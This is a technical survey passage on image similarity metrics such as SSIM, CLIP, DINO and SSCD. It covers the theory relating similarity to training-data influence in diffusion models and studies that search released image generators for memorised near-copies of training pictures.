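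In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched large collections for image pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, an embedding learned without captions. The pairs they found differed visibly, for example in the direction an animal faced, the number of objects, their colour or the viewpoint. The researchers built a test set from 150 of these pairs. Because they selected pairs on which CLIP and DINOv2 disagreed, their work shows that CLIP can give clearly different images very similar embeddings, but not how often it does.

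DINO comes from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021). Training feeds several crops of a photograph to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives both small and large crops, the teacher only large ones, and the loss trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. Because training uses no captions, the embedding can reflect details that no caption mentions. DINO similarity is again the cosine of two embeddings. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors.

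Recent work suggests that CLIP and DINO capture different parts of what people perceive. In *ScoreDial*, Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) predicted human ratings of pictures from the pictures' embeddings. For each of four qualities, they took 100 to 479 rated pictures, fitted a weighted sum of the embedding's entries to the ratings, and chose the best of several embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. CLIP was best for the visual complexity of rooms and for how much people wanted to eat a dish. DINOv2 was best for how slip-resistant a tyre tread looked, and DINOv3 for the translucency of soap. On held-out pictures, the procedure explained 61 to 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

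So the embeddings contain much of what people see, though none was best in every case. However, Tang and colleagues had to fit new weights for each quality, whereas cosine similarity uses the embedding unchanged. An embedding can therefore contain information about the translucency of a bar of soap that barely affects cosine similarity. People also rated single images, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of how well cosine similarity matches human judgements of pairs.

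### SSCD

Pizzi, Roy and colleagues developed SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) at Meta for content moderation and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). Once a moderator has decided about a picture, the platform needs to recognise it when other people upload it again as a screenshot, with a new caption or with deliberate edits. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if both come from the same original image, so two photographs of the same building by different tourists are not copies.

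SSCD is trained on batches of thousands of pictures, with two altered versions of each. The alterations include mirror flips, crops, colour changes, conversion to grey, strong blur, rotation, JPEG compression, and added text and emoji. A few versions blend two pictures or paste part of one into another, to imitate collages. The main loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second altered version in place of the caption. It trains the network to give both versions nearly the same embedding, so that changes such as flips and colour shifts have little effect on the result.

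A second term in the loss, the entropy term, spreads the embeddings out:

−(1/N) × Σ over images log(distance to the nearest image that is not a copy)

Because of the logarithm, moving the nearest unrelated picture from a distance of 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by as much as moving it from 0.5 to 1. The term therefore mainly affects pictures that are already close together, which usually show similar things. When Pizzi, Roy and colleagues increased its weight, copy detection improved but the embedding became less useful for classifying pictures. They see this as a conflict between the two tasks. Placing all red buses close together helps a classifier, but a copy detector should keep different photographs of red buses apart.

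SSCD compares two images by running each through its network, reducing the output to a vector of 512 numbers, scaling the vector to length 1 and taking the cosine between the two vectors. The main test was DISC2021, a collection of a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are edited copies of a reference. The measure was micro average precision, which is calculated from a single ranking of the matches for all queries, so a method does well only if a given similarity means the same thing for every query. SSCD scored 61.5 out of 100, DINO 32.2, and SimCLR, the general method from which SSCD was developed, 13.1. In a step-by-step comparison, the entropy term alone raised the score from 33.0 to 50.4, more than any other change.

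Pizzi and colleagues also tested SSCD on Copydays, a smaller and older dataset. When each query had its own ranking, SSCD's lead over the better of two DINO versions nearly disappeared. Its average precision on heavily edited copies was 86.6, against 82.8 and 86.1 for DINO. When all queries shared one ranking, SSCD led by more, with 98.1 against 92.3 and 88.4. Much of its advantage on Copydays therefore comes from similarity scores that are on a consistent scale across queries.

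A consistent scale makes it possible to set a threshold. According to *sscd copy detection*, the documentation of the released software, 90 per cent of the DISC pairs with a similarity above 0.75 are copies under one widely used version of the model. This precision depends on how common copies are in DISC as well as on the model. If 100 pairs exceed the threshold, 90 are copies and 10 are false alarms. In a collection where copies are ten times rarer, only 9 copies would exceed it alongside the same 10 false alarms, and the precision would drop to 47 per cent. The figure also doesn't measure how many copies score below 0.75.

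Researchers have used different similarity thresholds to detect copied training images in a generator's output. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) classifies an image as memorised if its similarity score is above 0.9 and as new if it is below 0.5. In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), only one of 2,365 control images exceeded 0.5, so even that low threshold gave few false alarms. But *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the threshold from the 0.6 of earlier studies to 0.85 because embryo images look alike. *SolidMark* (2025) objects to relying on any single threshold, since counting the images above it does not show how the similarities are distributed.

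High SSCD scores can mislead when pictures share a design. When building *MONET* (2026), a large public collection of pictures and captions, the developers used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates, including flipped, cropped and recoloured versions that a simpler method had missed. But they also report false matches between different pictures made from the same template, with similarities of 0.91 and 0.92. Pizzi and colleagues note that SSCD is not very sensitive to text, so it confuses pictures that consist only of text. They also note that it may mistake different photographs of the same landmark for copies, and that it can miss a copied fragment in a large collage. *Results and Findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, which reports on a competition for copy detectors, similarly found that severe crops and overlays on unrelated pictures were the hardest to detect, particularly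 when individual pixels had also been altered.

Differences between low SSCD scores are hard to interpret. SSCD is trained to place copies close together and everything else far apart, but not to place a van farther from a bus than another bus is. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 suggests that a picture is no longer a copy, but a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 may mean very little. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) gives an example where the five training pictures retrieved for one generated image had SSCD similarities between 0.24 and 0.39, and describes such scores as too close together for a clear decision. This is weak evidence, since it is a single image from a paper that promotes its own detector, but it is consistent with how SSCD was trained.

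### A bus and its mirror image

Comparing the generated picture of the red bus with its mirror image shows the differences between the metrics clearly. The mirrored bus faces the other way and its lettering runs backwards, but every object, colour and texture is still there.

Pixel distance would be large, because the front of the bus now lies on top of whatever was on the other side of the street. SSIM would be low in many places for the same reason, but windows that fall on plain sky or an even road would still score highly because they contain little structure that could differ. SSIM also depends on the size of the picture. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth transition from dark to light with its mirror image. The structure factor is 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 by 64, and −0.90 at 16 by 16. In the large image, the brightness hardly changes within one window, so the constant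 C₃ dominates the fraction. In the small image, the brightness changes steeply, and in opposite directions in the two versions.

LPIPS should also give a large distance, because it subtracts the two images' features at each position. Its deeper layers would reduce the distance where similar things appear on both sides, such as shop fronts to the left and right of the bus.

CLIP should give the pair a very high similarity score, since almost any caption that fits one picture fits the other, though the reversed lettering might lower the score a little. DINO and SSCD should also give high scores, because both were trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its mirror flip. SSCD would probably classify the pair as a copy, which is correct under its definition because both pictures come from the same original.

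| Metric | Needs aligned images? | Level of comparison | Type of score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Yes | Low: single pixels | Distance | Large change after a small shift; little response to blur |
| SSIM | Yes | Low: brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | Similarity | Reacts to shifts that people miss; overlooks changes of colour |
| LPIPS | Yes, but tolerates small shifts better | Low to middle: edges, textures and parts | Distance | Large distance when the same object appears elsewhere in the picture |
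| CLIP similarity | No | Semantic: what a caption might mention | Similarity | Near-identical scores for pictures that differ in direction, number or viewpoint |
| DINO similarity | No | Semantic, with more visual detail than CLIP | Similarity | Scores that are hard to compare from one query to the next |
| SSCD | No | Identity: whether both come from one original | Similarity | False matches between pictures with the same template; little meaning in differences between low scores |

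## What theory says about similarity and influence

For an idealised diffusion model that has learned its training task perfectly, a formula connects similarity and influence exactly. The formula shows why similarity search is a reasonable idea and where it fails.

### The ideal denoiser

Estimating the noise in a picture amounts to estimating the clean picture, since subtracting the noise leaves the clean picture behind. After rescaling, the noisy picture y is

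y = x + σ × noise

where x is a training image and σ is the noise level. A small σ means that y is almost clean.

Many training images could have led to the same y, so the model has to guess. Training minimises the squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, each weighted by its probability given y. If training uses every image equally often, Bayes' rule makes the probability of image i proportional to the chance of drawing exactly the noise that separates it from y. For Gaussian noise, this gives

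weight of image i = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σ over all training images exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

best estimate = Σ over all training images (weight × image)

Here dᵢ² is the squared distance between y and image i, which is the sum of their squared pixel differences. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* traces the result to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa.

Suppose that each "image" is a single number, the training set consists of 0, 1 and 4, and the noisy input is 0.8. The squared distances are 0.64, 0.04 and 10.24. At σ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 0.278, 0.923 and about a billionth, so the weights are 0.23, 0.77 and practically 0, and the estimate is 0.77. At σ = 3, the exponentials are 0.965, 0.998 and 0.566, so the weights are 0.38, 0.39 and 0.22, and the estimate is 1.29. The weights depend strongly on closeness at low noise and become more even as the noise increases. The same formula applies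 to real images, but they have thousands of pixels and lie much farther apart, so the noise has to be much stronger before the weights even out.

Generation runs from high noise to low noise. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a feedback loop in this process. The closer the unfinished picture comes to a training image, the more weight that image gets, and the more strongly it pulls the picture towards itself. In the example, the weight of 1 exceeds 0.99 by σ = 0.25. By the end, one image has all the weight and the model has reproduced it exactly. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise reports that a generator built directly on the formula only returns training images, and that smoothing the formula makes it produce new ones.

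In the last steps of this ideal model, the most similar training image is also the most influential one. But the formula uses the pixel distance between each training image and the unfinished, noisy picture at each step. Similarity search usually compares CLIP or DINO embeddings of the finished picture instead, and the formula does not justify that choice.

### Weight and influence

Even in the ideal model, an image's weight is not its counterfactual influence. Subtracting the estimate with image i from the estimate without it gives

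change = [weight of i / (1 − weight of i)] × (estimate − image i)

The first factor grows with the image's weight, and therefore with its closeness to the noisy input. The second is the difference between the estimate and the image, so an image that agrees with the estimate can disappear without changing it much. Removing each point in turn from the example gives these estimates:

| Point removed | Estimate at σ = 0.5 | Estimate at σ = 3 |
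|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

At low noise, similarity ranks the points correctly by influence, since removing 1 changes the estimate most and removing 4 doesn't change it. At high noise, 1 is still the closest to the input and still has the largest weight, but removing it changes the estimate by only 0.19, while removing the distant 4 changes it by 0.78.

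*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* derives a general formula, with the same two factors, for the effect of small changes in how much an image counts in training. Liu and colleagues' attribution method targets the squared change in the network's output on noisy versions of the query image. For an ideal denoiser, this is the square of the change above, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the noise level.

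Suppose the training set contains two copies of 1. At σ = 0.5, each copy has a weight of 0.43 and the estimate is 0.87. Removing one copy restores the original training set and lowers the estimate to 0.77, a change of only 0.10. Removing the single copy from the original set changed the estimate by 0.77. With ten copies, removing one changes the estimate by 0.003, even though each copy is as similar to the input as the single one was.

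*Integrated Influence* (2025) describes this as a bias in leave-one-out methods, which measure only the information unique to an example and miss what it shares with others. It proposes perturbing the training data instead of removing examples. Whether the omission is a bias depends on the question. The weights of 0.43 each might be better for crediting both copies for the output, but the change of 0.10 measures the effect of deleting one copy.

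A training image can have little influence on a model's prediction even for an exact copy of itself. K and Søgaard describe a classifier whose test example is identical to one of its training examples. If that example is far from the boundary between the classes, removing it hardly moves the boundary, and a different example nearer the boundary can affect the prediction more. They conclude that an identical training example is guaranteed to be the most influential only if the model memorises everything.

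**Lookalikes from outside the training set.** If someone owns the image 0.8, it matches the noisy input perfectly, but neither sum includes it unless the developer trained on it. Real models can also produce images that resemble ones outside their training set. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained models on 300 to 30,000 photographs of faces. They measured the pixel distance from each generated face to the nearest photograph in the training set and to the nearest in a set not used for training. With 1,000 training photographs or fewer, the nearest training photograph was much closer. With 3,000 or more, the two distances were about the same.

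A more sensitive metric might still have found a difference between the two sets. But for models beyond the memorising stage, a close pixel resemblance to a photograph was no evidence that the model had trained on it. Developers can avoid this problem by searching only their own training sets, but photographers who compare a generated picture with their own archive usually don't know which of their photographs the developer used.

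**Dissimilar influences.** The point 4 shows how an image unlike the input can still matter. In a real generator, the noisy early steps settle the layout and the overall pattern of light and dark. Many images have some weight at that stage, so a photograph of a harbour at dusk could help darken the lower half of a street scene, and its influence would be hard to guess from the finished picture. Once the noise is low, the ideal denoiser gives such a photograph practically no weight, but real networks can keep using parts of it.

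### From whole images to patches

A generator that followed the formula exactly could only return its training images. Real models make new images, so they must depart from the formula. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this departure to two properties of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. These networks compute each output pixel from a limited window of the input (locality) and apply the same computation everywhere in the image (equivariance).

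They worked out the best denoiser that has both properties. It is another weighted average, but it makes a separate guess for each pixel:

1. Take the patch of the noisy picture around the pixel.
2. Compare it with every patch of the same size, from every position in every training image.
3. Weight those patches by exp(−distance² / 2σ²), as before.
4. Average the patches' central pixels with these weights.

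Each part of the picture can now follow a different training image. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic and illustrate it with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser could generate only those two, but a local one with windows of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. One such picture has a black left half and a white right half. Its halves come from different training images, and neither image resembles the whole picture.

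To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the resulting images. They used small images of digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. The median r², the share of the variation between pixels that the formula explains, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and datasets. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. The windows shrink to less than about five pixels late in generation, so distant parts of a garment develop without any check on the total number of legs.

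This is unusually strong support for a theory of what a neural network does, because the theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli did calibrate the window sizes to the trained networks, so it involved some fitting. The theory also applies best to purely convolutional networks. Many generators add attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another directly. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the patch theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the whole-image formula on the same pictures. The patch theory was still the better description, but attention often turned the patch mosaic into a more coherent object.

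Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the training data rather than from convolutions. They show that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, also relies mainly on nearby pixels, and they trace this to correlations between pixels in the training images. Specialised datasets produce very different patterns of locality. Their formula, built on these correlations, matches trained networks better than earlier formulas do. If they are right, the region worth comparing depends on the whole dataset, and a standard square patch may be the wrong shape for a collection of, say, centred portraits. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar patch-matching rule for models that generate images from discrete tokens, using the number of mismatched tokens as the distance,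 so the general idea does not depend on continuous pixel values.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) turned the patch weights into an attribution method in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*. They add noise to the query image at five levels and take the patch around each pixel. For each patch, they compute the weights of all the patches in the training set, then add up the 100 largest from each training image. A training image's score is the total of these sums over all positions, averaged over the noise levels. The patches are 3 to 21 pixels across, with larger patches at higher noise. The method also compares the images at half resolution. It did much better than CLIP search in retraining tests, although it never uses the generator.

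Patch weights handle duplicates in the training set better than ordinary similarity scores do. Each weight is a share of a total over the whole training set, so copies split the credit. In the example with single numbers, adding a second copy reduces the first copy's weight from 0.77 to 0.43. This correction is too small, because the first copy's influence falls from 0.77 to 0.10. The weights also leave out the other factor in the influence formula, the difference between the estimate and the image.

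Zhao and colleagues describe attribution without model access as based on "perceived similarity" rather than "parametric causality". They defend it by arguing that different models generalise from the same data in similar ways, and that much of the relationship between data and output may therefore not depend on the model.

### Different training images, nearly the same picture

Models can generate similar images even when they have no training images in common. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, split celebrity faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, into non-overlapping sets, after removing near-duplicates so that the same photograph could not end up in both. They trained one model on each set, with between one and 100,000 images per model, and generated images from the same starting noise.

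When trained on up to 100 images each, the models reproduced their own training images, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of bedrooms and with a second type of network. This is a much stronger form of seed consistency than agreement between two models trained on the same data.

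The result complicates any attribution to single images. Searching each training set for the images most similar to one of these faces returns entirely different photographs for practically the same picture. Both lists may correctly identify the most similar images, but no photograph in either was necessary for the face, since a model trained without it generated practically the same one. Removing one photograph is a different intervention from replacing all 100,000, but it would be strange if removing one usually had the larger effect.

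Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan offer an explanation. They consider a linear denoiser, which can learn only two things from its training images: the average image, μ, and the covariance, Σ, which records how pixels vary together. Its estimate is

μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

where I is the identity matrix. Two large sets from the same collection have almost the same average and covariance, so their linear denoisers generate almost the same picture from the same noise. These pictures also resembled the ones that trained neural networks generated. The networks disagreed with one another more than the linear theory predicts, so the theory explains much of the agreement between models but underestimates their differences.

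In the linear theory, the variance between models trained on different sets of n images shrinks roughly as 1/n once n is large. Replacing a single image has an even smaller effect than replacing the whole set. For example, the average brightness of one pixel typically differs by about 0.4 per cent of the pixel's standard deviation between two separate sets of 100,000 photographs, while swapping one photograph for another typically changes it by about 0.001 per cent.

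The linear denoiser provides another example of dissimilar images with the same influence. The covariance contains each image's deviation from the average multiplied by itself, so reversing the deviation's sign makes no difference. An image and its negative around the average image therefore contribute equally to the covariance, even though every pixel brighter than average in one is darker than average in the other.

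A single training example's influence can be tiny without being zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks on a dataset about concrete, leaving out one example at a time. The resulting differences were very small, but an attribution method could predict them once the researchers averaged over a very large number of training runs.

Some pictures may also be more sensitive than others to changes in the training data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one case in which their two models, each trained on 100,000 faces, started from the same noise but produced different faces, diverging about halfway through. Near such a point, a small change in the training data could conceivably determine which face the model produces.

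A single training image matters most where there are few others nearby. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive a local version of the switch from copying to generalising. In their simplified model, behaviour at a given point depends on the expected number of training images within a fixed distance of it. If that number is close to zero, the diffusion model can only copy an isolated example there, and if it is large, the model can blend many examples. The same model can therefore copy in some regions and generalise in others.

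Merger and Goldt checked the prediction with models trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. For each training image, they measured the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours and counted how often a generated picture was at least ten times closer to that image than to any other. Isolated images had far more of these near-copies. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in crowded regions and lasted longest in sparse ones. They did not retrain without the isolated images, so they measured copying, not counterfactual influence. But if a model copies an isolated image, no other training image is an obvious substitute for it, so similarity should be a better guide to influence for an unusual photograph than for one of many pictures of a red bus.

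### Groups of images

Training data can still be important even when models agree. Both training sets in the experiment with celebrity faces came from the same collection, so the models could learn the same things from either set. A random half of a collection is easy to replace because the other half contains the same kinds of images. A much smaller group could be irreplaceable if it contained every image of a certain kind.

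Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan tested training sets that differ systematically. They sorted the training images along one of the main directions in which the images vary, then divided them into two sets with different averages, different variances or both. Models trained on these sets generated markedly less consistent pictures from the same noise. So the composition of the training set affects the output, even where no single image has a noticeable effect.

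In the example with single numbers, two copies of 1 have an influence of 0.10 each, or 0.20 in total, but removing both changes the estimate by 0.87.

Similarity search is therefore more plausible as a way to find groups of images that can stand in for one another. Duplicates and near-duplicates all rank highly because they look alike, so deleting the top-ranked images may remove them all at once. The method works less well for images that share only one property, such as evening light, because whole-image similarity may scatter them throughout the ranking. The result also depends on how many images the researcher deletes. With three copies of 1 in the training set, removing two lowers the estimate only from 0.91 to 0.77, but removing the third lowers it to almost 0.

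## Near-copies and similarity-based credit in released systems

Similarity should be the best guide to influence when a generator reproduces an unusual training picture almost exactly. Researchers have been looking for these near-copies in the output of released models since 2022. They couldn't retrain those models, so they compared generated pictures with training pictures and had to decide which matches were close enough to count as near-copies.

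### Searching Stable Diffusion for copies

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, counted a generated picture as a copy if any object in its foreground or background appeared identically in a training picture, ignoring small changes such as flips and crops. To choose a detector, they tested ten image embeddings on ten collections. In one collection, they had pasted altered objects from some pictures into others. SSCD scored 67 out of 100 at finding the sources of these objects, and CLIP scored 20. CLIP did better at finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, scoring 69 to SSCD's 46.

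They then drew 9,000 random captions from a 12-million-picture subset of the training data, generated one picture from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and searched the same subset for the closest match. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88 per cent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to their closest match, and visual inspection showed a significant amount of copying among them. None matched the picture whose caption was the prompt. Many copies were partial. For example, when a prompt included the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", a particular sofa appeared about 20 per cent of the time. The search must have missed copies of other training pictures, because the subset made up less than 0.6 per cent of the training data.

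Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of whole pictures and concentrated on those that the same model was most likely to have memorised:

1. Use CLIP to find the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each one's caption, with different seeds.
3. Flag a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures are nearly identical to one another.
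4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training pictures.

Different seeds normally produce different pictures, so a picture that recurs across seeds has probably been memorised. In step 3, the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of tiles, because whole-picture distance had matched unrelated pictures with the same grey background. To compare pictures with the training pictures, they used root mean squared error, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a match. By comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

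Of the 175 million generated pictures, 94 distinct ones met this rule, and a manual check of the 1,000 strongest candidates brought the reported total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, although the researchers had chosen captions that were more likely to produce copies. The same procedure extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated training pictures from Imagen, a larger Google model.

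Both searches used captions from the training data, which ordinary users rarely type. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 prompts from real users instead. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared them with 400 million training pictures, roughly 40 per cent of the total. About 1,200 of the generated pictures, or 1.2 per cent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. The search probably missed some copies, but it also returned false matches between pictures with simple textures or a similar style.

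The rates from these searches are not directly comparable because the searches used different prompts, models and definitions of a copy. Together, though, the searches show that released models sometimes reproduce training images, including in response to ordinary prompts.

### When a match points to one file

A match is strong evidence of influence if the model would have been very unlikely to generate the same picture without the matching training image. Nasr and colleagues extracted, for example, a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz at a distance of only 0.031 from a training photograph. A model could learn her face from other photographs, but it would hardly arrive at the same pose, lighting and background by chance. A generated portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but had a distance of more than 0.3 to every training picture. That portrait shows that the model had learned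 his face, but it doesn't identify which photographs the model learned it from.

The best evidence that a single training file influenced an output comes from pictures with no duplicates. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual pictures in Imagen's training set and succeeded with three, each of which occurred only once. No other file could easily have supplied the same details. Nobody retrained Imagen without these pictures to test their influence, but it is a safe inference. The same approach extracted nothing from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual pictures.

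Most of the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the search had targeted such pictures. Somepalli and colleagues found in 2022 that the training pictures that generated images matched most closely had an average of 34 copies, against about 12 for a random training picture. A match to a heavily duplicated picture is strong evidence that the copies as a group influenced the output, but deleting one of them would probably change nothing.

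Nasr and colleagues found some evidence for this by training small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They tested whether they could tell from a model's loss on a picture if it had trained on that picture. The easiest pictures to detect looked very unusual, while the hardest all had an identical copy in the dataset, from which the model could learn the same thing.

Logos and posters made up 14 per cent of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion. The same logo can appear in thousands of files that have little else in common, so a generated logo can be traced to the design but not to any one file.

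In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) found the same problem with product photographs. Print-on-demand shops place new artwork on a stock picture of a shirt, phone case or rug, so many files are identical outside the printed area. The researchers used 108 short product phrases, with added words such as "blue" or "floral", to generate 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find repeated templates, they masked the printed area and looked for pictures whose remaining parts had a CLIP similarity above 0.95, and they also searched by eye. They identified 67 templates, from 43 of the phrases. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. For many templates they found a matching picture online, but any shop using the same template could have supplied the file that the model learned from.

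**Plain pictures.** Distances can also be low because the pictures contain little that could differ. When Nasr and colleagues searched for copies in the output of their CIFAR-10 models, nearly all matches below a distance of 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. SSIM and CLIP did not solve the problem, so they compared the distance to the closest training picture with the average distance to the 50 closest, which worked. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but many other skies were about as close. Another generated picture was 0.07 from its nearest neighbour and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. Only the second was a copy, although its distance was larger. With this rule, they extracted 1,280 training pictures, about 2.5 per cent of the dataset.

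This relative rule is closer to a test of influence than a fixed threshold is, because it accounts for whether other training pictures could have served as substitutes. But it would miss a copied picture that has 50 duplicates in the training set, since its nearest neighbours would all be equally close. The rule therefore suits a search for a single responsible file better than a search for copying in general.

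### What people count as a copy

Thresholds are useful only if they agree with some independent judgement of what a copy is. *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces D-Rep, a set of 40,000 image pairs, each with one image generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one real image. Ten trained people labelled the pairs from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication). About a quarter of the pairs received a 4 or 5, and 16 per cent received a 0.

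On 4,000 of these pairs, SSCD similarity had a correlation of only 0.29 with the labels, so a straight-line fit to SSCD explains about 8 per cent of the variation in the labels. The correlation was 0.37 for CLIP, 0.39 for DINOv2 and 0.47 for the language model GPT-4V. The researchers also collected 100 pairs at the highest level for each of seven generators. On these pairs, each generator's average SSCD similarity was between 0.12 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 threshold used in the earlier searches.

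So searches based on SSCD probably miss many pictures that people would call copies. SSCD may still be good at its own task, which is to detect edited versions of one original. The labellers also gave high marks to pictures that showed the same subject in a different pose or position, and CLIP and DINOv2 tolerate such differences better.

The labels are evidence of likeness, not influence, because Wang, Sun and colleagues formed the pairs by matching users' prompts with the titles of real pictures and never looked for the training pictures that had shaped the output. Most labels also reflect one person's judgement, because the group voted only on about 600 uncertain pairs per labeller.

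Wang, Sun and colleagues used a detector trained on D-Rep, which reached a correlation of 0.56, to estimate that between 11 and 20 per cent of the pictures from six well-known generators replicated something in a collection of 12 million web pictures. The SSCD searches had found between 1 and 2 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from the looser definition of a copy, although the generators and prompts also differed. The developers of some of the six, including Midjourney, have not published the training data, so a match shows that the output resembles a picture on the web but not that the model trained on it.

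De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, separate recognising a famous work from reusing parts of it. They gave five generators the titles of 767 artworks, albums, films and other works. "The Dark Side of the Moon" usually produces the prism and rainbow of the Pink Floyd album cover instead of a lunar landscape. The researchers counted a work as recognised if the generated picture's CLIP similarity to a reference picture exceeded 0.7. To measure reuse, they divided the generated picture into 16 patches and counted those whose DINOv3 similarity to any patch of the reference exceeded 0.6.

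On artificial pairs that shared all, half, a quarter or none of their patches, the patch count gave 97, 51, 27 and 2 per cent respectively. SSCD was less consistent on the partial copies. Among real outputs that the D-Rep detector placed at its highest level, the share of reused patches ranged from 4 to 93 per cent. For works with a single well-known picture, Google's Imagen 4 produced a recognisable reference 62 per cent of the time and reused an average of 28 per cent of the patches. For Flux Schnell, an open model, the figures were 40 and 11 per cent. A single similarity score can therefore fail to distinguish copying a picture from alluding to it. Because famous pictures circulate in many versions, even a high share of reused patches rarely identifies one training file.

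### Copy checks in 2025 and 2026

Copy checks are now routine in papers on image generators, and many still use SSCD. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts an output as copied if its similarity exceeds 0.5, instead of relying on older lists of prompts that were supposed to produce copies. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets thresholds of 0.9 for copies and 0.5 for new pictures, and makes no guarantee about scores in between. This leaves out the hardest cases, so good results on the two clear groups may not carry over to partial copies.

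*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* tests its detector on 1,200 pairs, of which only about 25 are near-exact copies, and explains that such copies are rare and difficult to elicit from modern models. With so few, each missed copy lowers the detection rate by about four percentage points. Each of the roughly 1,000 pairs without copying combines a generated picture with a random training picture of the same class, which is easier to reject than a close lookalike. The results may therefore be too optimistic for a real search, which returns the closest lookalikes.

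A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how similar the training pictures are to one another. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues addressed this by measuring how similar each training picture was to its closest match among the others, and using those similarities as a baseline. If generated pictures are usually closer to the training set than its members are to each other, the model is probably copying. When a model was trained on 300 photographs of faces, almost all the faces it generated were extremely close to a training photograph. With the full set of 30,000, the distribution of similarities for generated faces largely overlapped with the baseline.

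Tang and colleagues used the same comparison in 2026 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 models that they had adapted to four kinds of pictures. They generated 50 pictures of each kind and measured the SSCD similarity to the closest training picture:

| Kind of picture | Training pictures | Average similarity of generated pictures | Highest similarity of a generated picture | Average similarity within the training set | Percentile of the highest within the training set |
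|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre treads | 984 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 16th |
| Room interiors | 100 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 74th |
| Food | 479 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 48th |
| Soap | 800 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 58th |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag the average tyre but none of the rooms. Neither is unusual relative to the training set, and Tang and colleagues conclude that no generated picture was unusually close to it.

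Flipped images in the training set make the tyre result less reassuring. To balance the set, the researchers had added three flipped versions of each of 150 tyres, so about 600 of the 984 files have a near-copy. SSCD is largely insensitive to mirror flips, so these files raise the similarity within the set. An exact copy of a training tyre might then look normal by comparison. Removing the flipped versions before computing the baseline would make the check stricter.

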